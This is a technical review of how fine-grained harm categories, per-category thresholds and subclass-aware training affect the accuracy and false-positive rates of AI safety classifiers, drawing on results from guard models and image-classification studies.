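*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (Son, Baek and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a different rule, in which a social network for children removes an image if it shows a child together with either a weapon or physical violence. The paper writes "A or B" as 1 − (1 − A)(1 − B), where A and B are each 1 if their output fires and 0 if it does not.

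The same expression gives the false positive rate of the any-category rule, provided that the outputs make their mistakes independently. A harmless text passes only if every output stays below its threshold. If each of K outputs has a false positive rate of f, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − f)^K

With f = 0.5% and 14 categories, this is 1 − 0.995^14, or about 6.8%. With 44 categories it is about 19.8%, so the outputs together would block about one harmless text in five, even though each one alone would flag only one in 200.

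| Number of categories | Combined false positive rate if each output has 0.5% | Rate each output needs for a combined 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.9% | 0.126% |
| 14 | 6.8% | 0.072% |
| 44 | 19.8% | 0.023% |
| 314 | 79.3% | 0.003% |

In practice, category outputs are correlated. They usually share a language model, so a harmless text that resembles harmful text can raise several scores at once. For example, a question about how a murderer in a novel hid the weapon might trigger the outputs for both violence and illegal activities. Outputs are also correlated when one category contains another. In OpenAI's system, any text that triggers the output for sexual content involving minors should also trigger the one for sexual content.

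Correlation of this kind lowers the combined rate. The rate would be 0.5% if all 14 outputs made their mistakes on the same texts, and 7.0% if no two of them made a mistake on the same text. The figure for independent outputs is therefore close to the worst case. The true rate could be far lower, so a developer has to measure it on harmless texts.

da Cruz Filho and colleagues did so with 600 harmless prompts, many of them chosen because they resembled harmful ones. With seven sigmoid outputs and the any-category rule, a classifier based on the small language model DistilBERT flagged 10.3% of them and caught 77.1% of harmful prompts. A generative classifier trained on the same labels flagged 3.8% and caught 70.8%. The generative model was over seven times as large and the two were at different points in the trade-off between recall and false alarms, so the comparison does not show which design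 is better.

The any-category rule also gives a harmful text several chances to be flagged. Adding an output for a harm that the classifier used to miss can be worth the extra false positives. If a developer only splits fraud into ten kinds of scam, the ten outputs produce their own false positives and help only with scams that the single fraud output missed.

### Setting the thresholds

One way to control the combined rate is to give each category its own threshold. Son and colleagues point out that scores from different outputs are often not comparable, so 0.42 might be strong evidence for one category and weak for another. Their method searches for the set of thresholds that gives the highest recall at a chosen precision. Because it scores the merged verdict, it accounts for the correlations automatically.

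Son and colleagues tested per-category thresholds on a Korean dataset with nine categories of hate speech, and also trained a classifier directly on the merged safe-or-unsafe decision. When they required 90% precision, recall was 94.4% with tuned thresholds and 90.7% with either a uniform threshold of 0.5 or the direct classifier. At 95% precision, the uniform threshold could not meet the requirement, and recall was 85.1% with tuned thresholds and 86.9% with the direct classifier. This comes close to a comparison between fine and coarse labels, and neither is consistently ahead. They also appear to have tuned and scored the thresholds on the same texts, which favours the system with nine thresholds over the one with a single threshold.

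HaloGuard 2.0 flags a response if one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. Lenin and colleagues chose these values on the test benchmarks, which could have inflated the reported scores. When they chose the values on half of each benchmark and scored the other half, mean F1 was 83.3 instead of 83.6, so the bias was small. Separate thresholds for each benchmark would have added about three points, but an operator could not reproduce that gain because live requests do not come sorted by benchmark. Operators do know whether they are checking a request or a response and whether it includes an image, and *PGuard* (2026) sets different thresholds for these cases.

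Tuning thresholds also requires harmless prompts. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues kept every threshold at 0.5 because their development set contained only harmful prompts. On such a set, lowering a threshold can improve the measured results but never worsen them, because there are no harmless prompts to flag by mistake.

Qwen3Guard offers a coarser adjustment through its "controversial" verdict. To create the labels for it, the developers trained pairs of models on different proportions of safe and unsafe examples and marked a text as controversial when the two disagreed. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares 4-billion-parameter versions with and without this label on prompts from OpenAI's moderation dataset and from Aegis, an NVIDIA dataset with a stricter policy. Without the label, F1 was 70.2 on OpenAI's dataset and 86.1 on Aegis. With it, counting controversial texts as unsafe gave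 67.9 and 90.9, and counting them as safe gave 80.2 and 75.3. The label improved F1 only when the operator's choice of setting matched the dataset's policy.

### Multi-label outputs trained on single labels

A classifier with sigmoid outputs can assign a text to several categories, but it can learn which categories occur together only from texts labeled with more than one. In the distillation study, Llama Guard 3 gave two categories to 13 of the 25,997 unsafe prompts (0.05%) in the commercially licensed part of the data. The rest of the training data and the test set had no prompts with two categories. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers had a multi-label format but could not learn from these labels which harms occur together.

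The tendency to assign one category per text may go back to the first Llama Guard. Its output format allows a list of categories, but its annotators recorded only one per text, and the category counts for its 13,997 prompts add up to exactly 13,997. Krasnodębska and colleagues found the same pattern when they used Llama Guard 3 to produce first-draft labels, 99% of which named a single hazard. But a text can fit more than one category. In a batch that OpenAI selected for labelling, about 40% of texts had at least one undesired label, and figures from Markov and colleagues imply that those texts averaged about 1.3 labels each.

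Missing labels can train a classifier to overlook categories that apply. If the message about the 15-year-old's photographs were labeled only "threat", binary cross-entropy would push down the outputs for privacy and sexual content involving minors, even though both apply. The verdict is less affected than the category predictions, because one high output is enough to block the message.

In the distillation study, the generative classifier copied its teacher and never named two categories on the test set. The classifiers with sigmoid outputs named two or three in 4.5% to 8.2% of their unsafe verdicts. These extra categories could be correct, or they could result from uncertainty between similar categories. The test set cannot show which, because it labels each prompt with only one category.

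The small classifiers may have copied other weaknesses from the teacher too. On harmful advice, F1 was only about 0.20 for every model, including the 8-billion-parameter teacher. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute this to the category's definition, because models of very different sizes did similarly badly. But the small models learned from the teacher's labels, so if the teacher marked harmful advice as safe, they would have learned to do the same, however clear the definition was.

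## Why training on subcategories can improve a safe-or-unsafe decision

A fine label adds a term to a classifier's loss that depends only on how the classifier divides probability among the kinds of harm, so it isn't obvious why it should improve the safe-or-unsafe decision. Most research on the question uses image classifiers. Image datasets often have labels at several levels of detail, so a researcher can train two networks on the same pictures, one with the label "dog" and the other with the label "chihuahua", and change almost nothing else.

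### The loss decomposition

Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, train a network on subclasses and add up the subclass probabilities to get a coarse prediction. Their loss splits into the same two parts as that of a classifier with exclusive harm categories, except that both coarse classes can have subclasses. If a text belongs to subclass i of the coarse class C, and the network gives each subclass j a probability q_j, the fine loss is

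−ln q_i = −ln Q − ln(q_i / Q)

where Q is the total probability of the subclasses in C. The first part is the coarse loss. The second, the within-class loss, equals

ln(1 + Σ_{j in C, j ≠ i} q_j / q_i)

which is zero only if the network gives no probability to the other subclasses in C.

A classifier might give a request for help with fraud the probabilities benign 0.2, fraud 0.5 and self-harm 0.3. The probability of harm is 0.8, so the coarse loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.223. The within-class loss is ln(1 + 0.3/0.5) = 0.470. They add up to the fine loss, −ln 0.5 = 0.693. About two thirds of the fine loss comes from confusing fraud with self-harm, an error that makes no difference to an operator who blocks both.

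Each loss affects training through its slope with respect to the classifier's raw scores. Training lowers a score when the slope is positive and raises it when the slope is negative.

| Raw score | Slope of coarse loss | Slope of within-class loss | Slope of fine loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Fraud | −0.125 | −0.375 | −0.500 |
| Self-harm | −0.075 | 0.375 | 0.300 |

For a fraud example, fine and coarse labels lower the benign score by the same amount. The fine loss also lowers the self-harm score, while the coarse loss raises it slightly because a high score for any harmful class makes the verdict "unsafe". To lower the self-harm score while raising the fraud score, the network needs features in its shared layers that distinguish fraud from self-harm. Fine labels can improve the verdict only if those features also help to separate harmful texts from harmless ones.

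### When the within-class loss helps

Pirovano and colleagues describe the within-class loss as a regulariser, a term that steers training towards certain solutions among those that fit the data equally well. A large network can fit the coarse labels of a small training set in many ways, some of which rely on chance patterns in that set. The within-class loss steers training towards solutions that also separate the subclasses, and these may generalise better. With a small network and plenty of data, few solutions fit the coarse labels well, and the extra task takes up some of the network's limited capacity.

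Their experiments fit this account. They trained networks with one hidden layer on handwritten digits, cursive Japanese characters, clothing and small photographs, each divided into two coarse classes of four subclasses. Fine labels gave better accuracy on the coarse task when training data was scarce, but lost their advantage as the data grew. Adding neurons improved the results with fine labels relative to those with coarse labels. On the Japanese characters, the network with fine labels also became less accurate on its own training images as it fell behind, which suggests that it had difficulty fitting the harder task.

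The grouping of the subclasses mattered too. Fine labels were consistently better than coarse ones when the task was to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars, but never when it was to separate cats and dogs from cars and trucks. Wheels and paws are enough to tell vehicles from animals, so a network that also learns to tell cats from dogs is learning a distinction the coarse task doesn't need. In the mixed grouping, cats and dogs are on opposite sides, so the boundary between them is part of the coarse task. Pirovano and colleagues use the term "boundary redundancy" for the extent to which the fine task requires boundaries that the coarse task does not.

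The researchers controlled redundancy directly in an artificial dataset of points on eight concentric circles, which alternated between two coarse classes. When each circle was its own subclass, every fine boundary was also a coarse boundary. Fine labels then helped when data was scarce and never did worse than coarse labels. The advantage shrank as the researchers mixed several subclasses on each circle. They found no general way to measure redundancy in real data, but the accuracy of a simple linear classifier on the coarse task is a rough guide. Across different groupings of the clothing images, fine labels tended to help less when the linear classifier did better (correlation −0.62).

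Harmful requests seem closer to the mixed grouping than to animals and vehicles. A fraudulent sales letter resembles an honest sales letter more than it resembles a question about self-harm, so a classifier that learns the boundary around fraud has learned part of the safe-or-unsafe boundary. Learning the boundary between two kinds of investment scam helps much less. This is a reason to separate harms that resemble different harmless requests, but not to keep subdividing each harm. The argument is weaker if a language model's internal activations already contain a direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. A linear classifier would then do well on the safe-or-unsafe decision, and fine labels would add little.

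The size of modern classifiers makes it even harder to predict whether fine labels will help. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 examples has 80,000 parameters per example, so by the simple rule it should do better with fine labels. But Pirovano and colleagues tested convolutional networks, a common design for images, and the largest (AlexNet) showed a transition in the opposite direction at very high ratios of parameters to examples. They don't explain this result, and they did not test transformers, the architecture of nearly all language models. They also suggest multiplying the within-class loss by a weight of at most 1, tuned for each dataset, but did not try it. With a weight of 0.5, the loss for the fraud request above would be 0.223 + 0.235 = 0.458.

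### Common features and subclass features

Hong, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?*, attribute the gain to the features a network learns to detect. In their account, a typical picture of a cat contains both common features that nearly all cats share, such as the shape of the ears, and subclass features that belong to one breed, such as a type of fur. A hard picture, such as a close-up of the fur, has subclass features but no common ones, along with distracting traces of the opposite class.

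With k breeds and coarse labels, the fur of any one breed appears about 1/k as often as the ears, so the neurons that respond to that fur grow about k times more slowly than those that respond to ears. Once the ears are enough to classify almost every training picture, the loss is close to zero, so further training changes little and the response to fur stays weak. Fine labels make each breed its own class, in which the fur is as frequent as the ears, so the network learns both at a similar rate.

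Hong and colleagues prove a version of this for a two-layer convolutional network. When trained on coarse labels, the network classifies easy examples almost perfectly, but its error rate on hard ones stays above a fixed level for any training time within a polynomial limit. When the network is trained on fine labels, its error rate on both easy and hard examples approaches zero as the dimension of the data grows.

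The proof rests on the strong assumptions that all features are equally strong and uncorrelated, that the labels contain no errors, and that the number of subclasses is neither very small nor extremely large. It also assumes that the test data has the same subclasses as the training data and that all the training examples are easy. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that this last assumption exaggerates the effect. The assumption also fits safety datasets poorly, because their developers often include hard examples on purpose.

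Many harmful requests might state a wish to hurt someone or to avoid the police. A polite request for a brochure that guarantees investors a 40% return does neither. If most harmful training examples state their purpose openly, a classifier trained with only safe and unsafe labels may not learn that guaranteed returns are a sign of fraud. Adding a fraud label makes it more likely to learn this.

### Evidence from image classifiers

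Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) provide the clearest early evidence in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*. They trained the same network on the same images with either coarse or fine labels, changing only the last layer, which needs one output per class. They then scored both versions on the coarse task.

| Coarse task | Fine classes | Accuracy with coarse labels | Accuracy with fine labels |
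|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or vehicle | 10 | 98.42% | 99.20% |
| Dog or cat | 10 | 92.68% | 94.67% |
| Fruit or vegetable | 17 | 89.65% | 93.15% |
| 10 groups of animals | 50 | 81.42% | 83.44% |
| 20 groups of animals, plants and objects | 100 | 85.04% | 85.05% |

On the three binary tasks, fine labels on less than 40% of the images gave better accuracy than coarse labels on all the images. The gain from fine labels was smaller with more coarse classes. On one dataset it fell from 2.69 points with five coarse classes to 0.01 with 20, probably because telling many coarse classes apart already requires a wide range of features. A safe-or-unsafe classifier has only two classes, so this evidence suggests that fine labels help this kind of classifier most.

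Fine labels also require more outputs, which make the network slightly larger. To check whether the added size caused the gain in accuracy, Chen and colleagues added a layer to the network trained on coarse labels. On the four tasks where fine labels had helped, the extra layer changed accuracy by between −0.69 and +0.08 points, so size does not explain the gain.

They also regrouped the ten classes of the animal-or-vehicle dataset at random. The natural grouping had the smallest gain from fine labels, at 0.78 points, and a mixed grouping had the largest, at 2.78. This difference does not by itself support boundary redundancy, because the mixed groupings had more errors to begin with. Mixed groupings had no advantage when the gain is measured as a share of errors. Fine labels removed about half of the errors in the natural grouping and 42% in the mixed grouping with the largest gain.

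Hong and colleagues trained a vision transformer on 12.7 million images labeled with 38 to 21,843 classes, then trained it further to decide whether an image showed a living thing. The error rate was 7.90% when both stages used the two-way labels, 7.55% when the first stage used 38 classes, and 6.56% when it used all 21,843. They ran each setting only once, but the error fell almost steadily as the labels became finer.

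Fine labels can also help a model cope with data from new sources. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) tested this with *ImageNet*, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, and found that initial training on all the classes made models most robust to such changes. Merging classes reduced robustness, but going down to 85 classes and then 37 reduced it no further, and the next clear loss came at 17. Even with far fewer classes, the model was more robust than one trained from scratch. A few dozen classes may therefore provide much of the benefit, although the number could be quite different for harmful text.

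### Noisy, arbitrary and thin labels

These gains depend on accurate fine labels. Chen and colleagues randomly changed some fine labels in the animal-or-vehicle task but kept every image in its correct coarse class, so a cat might be relabeled "horse" but never "truck".

| Probability of randomising a fine label | Change in accuracy relative to coarse labels |
|---|---|
| 0% | +0.78 points |
| 1% | +0.52 points |
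| 3% | +0.13 points |
| 10% | −0.30 points |
| 30% | −0.70 points |

At 10% noise, the fine labels did more harm than good, even though none of the errors changed the coarse label. Harm labels could easily be this noisy, because annotators must choose between overlapping categories such as threat and harassment, and many developers use another model's output as labels. However, random errors may be worse than typical annotation errors. A threat mislabeled as harassment still shares many features with real harassment, whereas a picture of a cat mislabeled as a horse has little in common with most pictures of horses.

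Good fine labels must also divide the data in a way relevant to the coarse task. Hong and colleagues trained a network on 500,000 photographs of plants, animals and other organisms from the iNaturalist database, then tested it on 11 broad groups. Its error rate was 5.25% when trained only on labels for the 11 groups, 4.79% when trained on 1,103 biological classes, and at least 6.10% when trained on randomly assigned classes.

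The experiments also used clusters that an algorithm made from image features. When the algorithm split each broad group separately, the error rate was 5.14% with 22 clusters and 5.37% with 22,528, compared with a baseline of 5.25%. When it clustered the whole dataset, so that one cluster could contain members of several groups, the error rate was always above the baseline. The equivalent of these mixed clusters in safety data would be topic labels such as "chemistry" or "medicine", which apply to both harmful and harmless texts. Training on these could teach a classifier to recognise the subject but not misuse.

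Very fine labels can leave too few examples in each class. On iNaturalist, training with 6,485 biological classes, which averaged about 77 images each, gave an error rate of 4.84%, slightly above the minimum. Giving every image its own class raised the error rate to 6.54%, because the network then had to rely on incidental differences between pictures. If the first Llama Guard's training prompts were spread over the 314 classes of AIR 2024, each class would have about 45 prompts.

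### Training for the worst subclass

A developer can use subclass labels without asking the classifier to predict them. In worst-subclass training, the classifier still outputs only "safe" or "unsafe", and the labels determine which examples get the most weight. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Worst-subclass training minimises

max_c (1/n_c) Σ_{i in subclass c} loss(x_i, y_i)

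where n_c is the number of training examples in subclass c, and y_i is the coarse label of the text x_i.

Suppose 95% of harmful requests are of common kinds and 5% are of a rare kind. One classifier has a loss of 0.05 on the common kinds and 1.20 on the rare kind, while another has 0.12 and 0.40. Ordinary training minimizes average loss, which favors the first classifier (0.108 versus 0.134). The second is better under worst-subclass training, which minimizes the highest loss on any subclass. Worst-subclass training is therefore a direct remedy for hidden stratification, unless the rare requests are inherently hard to classify.

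Sohoni and colleagues developed a method called GEORGE for data without subclass labels. Their reasoning is that a classifier must treat two examples alike if its features do not distinguish them. If it does much worse on one subclass than on another, the two must therefore be at least partly separable in its features. GEORGE works in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the coarse labels.
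2. Take the activations of its last layer before the output, compress them to fewer dimensions, and cluster the examples of each coarse class separately. The method chooses the number of clusters automatically and searches for small clusters that a standard algorithm would merge into larger ones.
3. Train a new classifier to minimise the loss on the worst cluster.

On a dataset of land and water birds, where 95% of the birds appear against their usual background, GEORGE raised accuracy on the worst subclass from 63.3% to 76.2%, while overall accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7%. In a task of detecting blond hair in photos of faces, it raised accuracy on blond men, the worst subclass, from 40.3% to 53.7%. Training with the true subclass labels raised that accuracy to 89.3%. GEORGE brought no improvement on images of skin lesions.

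The clusters for the blond-hair task explain the gap. One cluster contained 88% of the blond men, but they made up only 14% of its members. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from a large pretrained image model instead, this figure rose to 93%, and accuracy on the worst subclass rose to 87.3%, close to the result with true labels. On the other datasets, the pretrained features did worse than GEORGE's own. A developer of a safety classifier could try both, since a language model supplies pretrained features from the start.

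Even without the third step, the clusters can help a developer find problems. On the bird dataset, the ordinary classifier's accuracy was 97.3% overall but 76.8% on the worst cluster. The worst-cluster figure was much closer to the true accuracy on the worst subclass, 63.3%, though still too high.

Results on text are less encouraging. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets, including online comments labelled as toxic or not. In the main comparison, where no method had subgroup labels, ordinary training got 63.2% accuracy on the worst subgroup of the comments, and the best alternative got 68.6%. The worst-group method that GEORGE uses got 61.5%, since without subgroup labels or clusters it could only balance the two coarse classes. Yang and colleagues also found that, on representative datasets, models with higher worst-subgroup accuracy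 tended to have lower worst-case precision. A safety classifier trained to improve worst-subgroup accuracy might catch more rare harms but also raise more false alarms.

### From image classes to kinds of harm

The loss decomposition is arithmetic, so it holds for text as well as images. But it does not apply to classifiers with a separate yes-or-no output for each category, because their loss does not contain the coarse loss as a separate part. For these classifiers, the argument for fine labels depends on the features the labels teach.

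That case may also be weaker for language models. The networks in these experiments mostly learned their features from scratch, while a safety classifier usually starts from a language model that already has features for many rare harms, so training only has to connect those features with the label "unsafe".

Some designs freeze the language model, so it can't learn new features. Fine labels can still help, because a linear classifier draws only one straight boundary, while several together can draw a bent one that may fit the edge of the harmful region better. Chen and colleagues cite 2008 work by Fradkin in which dividing classes into subclasses improved linear classifiers but not more flexible ones.

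*Beyond Hate* (2026) describes content moderation models that classify posts combining text and images. Training them on labels for incivility and intolerance as well as a coarse label for hatefulness improved predictions of all three. This supports the idea that coarse and finer labels complement each other. However, a post can be rude without being hateful, so incivility is not a subcategory of hate, and these labels add a second way of judging a post. The result may therefore not carry over to a taxonomy that only divides hate into narrower kinds.

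### Harms absent from training

All the gains described so far are for subclasses with examples in the training data. Worst-subclass training takes the maximum loss over those subclasses, so a harm without examples has no influence on the result. GEORGE can find a harm that nobody has named, such as gambling requests in a catch-all category, but only if the training data contains such requests.

The theory of common and subclass features predicts no benefit for an absent subclass either. Hong and colleagues assume that features are uncorrelated, so learning the signs of fraud and self-harm does not help a network detect the signs of a third harm. It can recognise the new harm only by the common features, which it can learn just as well from coarse labels. But real harms overlap. A fake investment fund and a rigged betting site, for example, both deceive people about their chances of making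 money. If a classifier learned from fine labels to detect deception in general, it might catch the betting site too, but the proof does not cover this possibility.

Yang and colleagues tested several image tasks with subgroups that were absent from training. Rebalancing the data used to train the final layer lowered worst-subgroup accuracy by 0.4 points on these tasks. It raised that accuracy by 8.1 points where the problem was a misleading correlation and by 11.9 points where one class had too few examples. The comparison does not test finer labels directly, because the methods had no subgroup labels, but it shows that a method can greatly improve accuracy on neglected subgroups without helping on absent ones.

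Mukherjee, Garg and Roy (2021), in *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift*, improved accuracy on subclasses absent from training by up to 3% by adding labels coarser than those the task required. For example, a network that had to distinguish small vehicles from large ones would also learn that both are vehicles and not living things. It would then have to classify school buses after seeing only fire engines and double-decker buses as examples of large vehicles. The equivalent for a safety classifier is to add the safe-or-unsafe label when training it to predict categories, which might help it assign a new kind of scam to fraud. The result is not evidence about adding finer labels to a safe-or-unsafe task, which has no coarser level above it.

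Another approach is to flag texts that look unlike anything in the training data. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) tested image classifiers and found that the effect of label detail on this kind of detection depends on the method. One method, Relation, did much worse with coarse labels. Flagging unfamiliar texts is more useful for choosing what to send to a human reviewer than for deciding what to block, because a system that blocked every unfamiliar request would also block harmless questions on new subjects.

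To help, fine labels would also have to improve on what coarse labels already achieve, for example in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*.

### Dividing the harmless class

Harm taxonomies normally divide only the harmful texts. Harmless texts have a single class, so their within-class loss is always zero, and fine labels add nothing to what the classifier learns directly from them. Pirovano, Hong, Chen and their colleagues all divided both sides of the coarse task, with Chen and colleagues using five breeds of dog and five kinds of cat. These studies may therefore overstate the gain from a taxonomy that divides only harm.

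Suppose a developer splits harmless texts into sales writing and everything else, and a classifier gives an honest sales letter a probability of 0.5 for sales writing, 0.2 for other harmless text and 0.3 for fraud. The coarse loss is −ln 0.7 = 0.357, and the split adds a within-class loss of 0.336, which pushes the classifier to learn what honest sales writing looks like. Hong and colleagues would call the letter a hard example of the harmless class, since it lacks the usual signs of an innocent request and contains traces of fraud. Dividing the harmless class should therefore mainly reduce false positives.

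The skin-lesion data shows how much variation a single harmless class can hide. Sohoni and colleagues found that 48% of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. The ordinary classifier's AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.922 on benign images without a patch. On those that had required a biopsy, a group that GEORGE discovered in 70% of its runs, it was 0.875. Cooking questions could likewise raise a safety classifier's overall score while it wrongly flagged a nurse's question about overdoses.

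Boundary redundancy suggests choosing harmless subclasses that each lie close to a kind of harm, such as honest sales letters, medical questions about overdoses and crime fiction. Learning to recognise these should help to locate the safe-or-unsafe boundary, whereas separating recipes from travel advice would add a boundary far from any harm.

Dividing the harmless class also spreads its probability over more classes, so an operator who uses only the most probable class will block more harmless texts. Comparing the total probability of the harmless classes with that of the harmful classes avoids this error, as well as the opposite error when the harmful class is divided.

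## What finer labels do for harms already on the list

A detailed taxonomy can improve a classifier's verdicts by changing the examples it trains on, the labels it learns to predict, or the rule that turns its outputs into a decision. Published results rarely separate these effects. HaloGuard 1.0 uses its taxonomy mainly to plan training examples, and the taxonomy categorizes harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

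### Subcategories as a plan for training data

HaloGuard's developers at Astroware AI wrote 46 policy files, 29 on harms such as violence and fraud and 17 on ordinary subjects such as education and programming. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, the files divide into 490 categories and 2,940 subcategories. Many of the subcategories are not kinds of harm. The ordinary subjects account for 524, and the other 2,416 include harmless topics close to each harm as well as the harms themselves.

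For each harmful subcategory, the policy file lists words it shares with legitimate requests and the legitimate requests most easily confused with it. The entry for arson lists "accelerant" and "ignition point" as shared words and fire investigation as a likely confusion. A language model then writes a harmful request and a harmless counterpart that shares its topic and much of its vocabulary but has a legitimate purpose, such as legal, historical or forensic study. The developers argue that this only works with narrow subcategories, because "violence", unlike arson, is too broad to have a close harmless counterpart.

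The finished dataset has 1,259,451 examples. About 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harm, and 17% are ordinary requests. The classifier learns to write one of 75 labels, each of which combines a verdict with a broader category, and never predicts the 2,940 subcategories. The benchmarks score only the verdict, but an operator can also use the category, for example to send some kinds of requests to human review. Most of the detail in the taxonomy therefore affects which texts the classifier is trained on, but not their labels.

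The 0.8-billion-parameter version had a mean F1 of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks, and the 4-billion version had 92.1. The best of eight earlier open classifiers, PolyGuard-Qwen, scored 87.0. The smaller version had a false positive rate of 4.3%. For the larger version, the paper gives 4.7% in one table and 3.5% in another. The smaller version beat the best earlier classifiers on the WildGuardMix test set, 95.9 to 88.9, but trailed on the first Aegis dataset, 86.7 to 91.4.

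No experiment in the paper varies how detailed the taxonomy is. HaloGuard also differs from its competitors in its base model, million-plus synthetic examples, harmless counterparts, training on disguised requests and coverage of 46 languages. The developers also took phrasing from the training sets of several benchmarks, including WildGuardMix, which could have helped HaloGuard on the matching tests. That can't fully explain its results, since the WildGuard classifier trained on the same source and scored only 88.9 on the WildGuardMix test.

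A direct test would have the same language model generate the same number of paired examples, once from the 46 policy files alone and once from all the subcategories. The developers expect the broad instructions to produce a few typical cases repeatedly, which is plausible. If they are right, a detailed taxonomy is a good way to get varied data. But the test would not show whether training the classifier to predict finer labels on that data improves it.

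### Letting category outputs change the verdict

GLiGuard, a small classifier from Fastino Labs with 0.3 billion parameters, predicts harm categories, and its developers tested what happens when those predictions can change the verdict. It scores labels instead of writing an answer. Its input is a text list of tasks and their possible labels, with a marker before each label, followed by the prompt or response to judge. The network processes the whole sequence at once, and a small additional network converts its activations at each marker into a score for that label.

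The tasks include the safe-or-unsafe verdict, 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies. All of them share one network, and training minimises the sum of their losses. To prepare the classifier for operators who want only some of the labels, training shuffles the order of the labels, drops each label with 15% probability and drops whole tasks with 5% probability.

The training texts come from WildGuardMix, which has safe-or-unsafe labels but not these 14 categories. The developers had GPT-4.1 assign a category to each unsafe example and automatically labeled every safe example "benign". The category task therefore includes the safe-or-unsafe decision again, because choosing "benign" amounts to choosing "safe".

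*GLiGuard* compares the F1 scores of four rules for deciding whether to block a prompt. The simplest uses only the binary output. Another also blocks the prompt if the category task returns anything other than "benign", a third does the same with the jailbreak task, and the last blocks if either task does.

| Outputs that can block a prompt | OpenAI moderation | AEGIS2.0 | SimpleSafetyTests | HarmBench | WildGuardMix | Mean |
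|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 73.0 | 85.7 | 93.4 | 95.8 | 87.4 | 87.0 |
| Binary, harm category | 69.0 | 85.2 | 97.7 | 99.0 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| Binary, jailbreak strategy | 70.3 | 84.5 | 95.6 | 98.5 | 87.3 | 87.2 |
| All three | 66.9 | 84.4 | 98.7 | 99.3 | 87.4 | 87.3 |

An extra output can only add flags. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench consist mostly of clearly harmful prompts, so additional flags are nearly always correct there, and adding the category output raised F1 by 4.3 and 3.2 points. On the other three benchmarks, F1 changed by −4.0, −0.5 and +0.1. So the rise in the mean from 87.0 to 87.7 depends on the choice of benchmarks, and an operator whose traffic is mostly harmless should expect a worse result. The developers chose this rule because it had the best mean on these same benchmarks, so the measured gain is slightly larger than it would be on new data.

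For responses, mean F1 across the four benchmarks was 82.7 both with and without the category output. F1 rose by 2.1 points on HarmBench and fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points on the other three.

All four rows of the table come from the same trained network. The binary output uses shared layers that had already been trained on harm categories, so if fine labels improved those layers, its 87.0 includes the improvement. The experiment measures the effect of changing the decision rule while the training labels stay the same. It also doesn't show that adding the 14 categories works better than adding a second binary output, since any second output gives a harmful prompt another chance to be flagged. Lowering the threshold of the original binary output might have had a similar effect.

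The WildGuard classifier offers a rough comparison, because it trained on the same texts without the 14 categories. Its mean F1 was 88.0 on prompts and 82.4 on responses, close to GLiGuard's 87.7 and 82.7. But WildGuard also differs in having 7 billion parameters and writing its verdicts as text, so the categories could have raised or lowered GLiGuard's scores even though the two models scored about the same.

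The drawback, false positives, is easier to see. The GLiGuard developers found that their classifier often reacted to single words. It labelled "Like a gun?" as violence and a question about asking someone on a date as sexual content. Some of the apparent errors may come from wrong labels in the benchmarks, one of which marks a request to find a hit man as safe.

The HaloGuard developers tried to count such mistakes. They reviewed 1,420 of their classifier's errors against their own policy and blamed the benchmark for 77% of the classifier's apparent misses on harmful requests, but for only 3% of its false positives. Judging errors by the policy that shaped the classifier tends to favor the classifier, yet they still excused very few false positives. If GLiGuard is similar, its losses on OpenAI's dataset come mostly from its own errors.

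Categories can also guide a second look at the same item. *Beyond the Explicit* (2026) describes a system for detecting implicit harm in short videos. A first pass picks a candidate category, and a second checks the evidence against that category's criteria. When the researchers replaced the two passes with a single pass that had all the same definitions, macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each category) fell from 78.04 to 64.36. The result supports checking one category at a time, but like the GLiGuard comparison, it concerns the decision procedure and not the training labels.

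### Training with and without extra labels

None of these experiments compares the same classifier trained on the same texts with and without harm categories. A few others nearly do this, but each also changes something else.

The closest match is *WildGuard* (2024), which trained one model to judge whether a prompt is harmful, whether a response is harmful and whether a response is a refusal. It compared this model with separate models trained for each task on the same data. The joint model did better on all tests but one, which measured refusal detection. Extra labels can therefore improve harm judgments without extra texts. However, these labels answer different questions about a conversation, while harm categories subdivide the answer to one question. Learning to recognise a refusal might help a classifier judge responses in a way that learning to separate fraud from theft would not.

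*SafeAtlas-VL* reports a much larger gain, from graded labels. Its developers ran three existing safety classifiers on requests and responses about images and combined the results into five levels, from "safe core", which all three labeled safe, to "unsafe core", which all three labeled unsafe. The middle levels contain the cases where the classifiers' labels differed. The developers checked the order of the levels on requests with known labels, and the unsafe share rose from 2.7% at the lowest level to 96.5% at the highest.

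They then trained models of three sizes on either two levels or five, and size made little difference. Mean F1 on 11 tests was between 67.8 and 68.3 with two levels and between 77.9 and 78.7 with five. Adding an output layer that accounts for the order of the levels raised the mean to between 80.4 and 81.2.

The ten-point gain cannot be attributed to the labels alone, because the five-level version also had more training data. The two-level version was trained only on the extremes and left out the difficult examples near the boundary. A fairer comparison would keep all the examples and give each a binary label, for example by counting the top three levels as unsafe, as the developers do in their benchmark. The levels also measure how dangerous or doubtful a text is, not what kind of harm it involves. The result is therefore better evidence for keeping ambiguous examples than for dividing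 harm into subcategories.

*From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025), a study of harmful memes, has a similar problem. It finds a notable drop in F1 when a classifier trains on binary labels alone in the last two of its three training stages. The richer labels it normally uses include written reasoning about each meme, so the benefit could come from the explanations. The comparison by Son and colleagues on Korean hate speech remains the closest to a test of categories against a merged label, and neither approach was consistently ahead.

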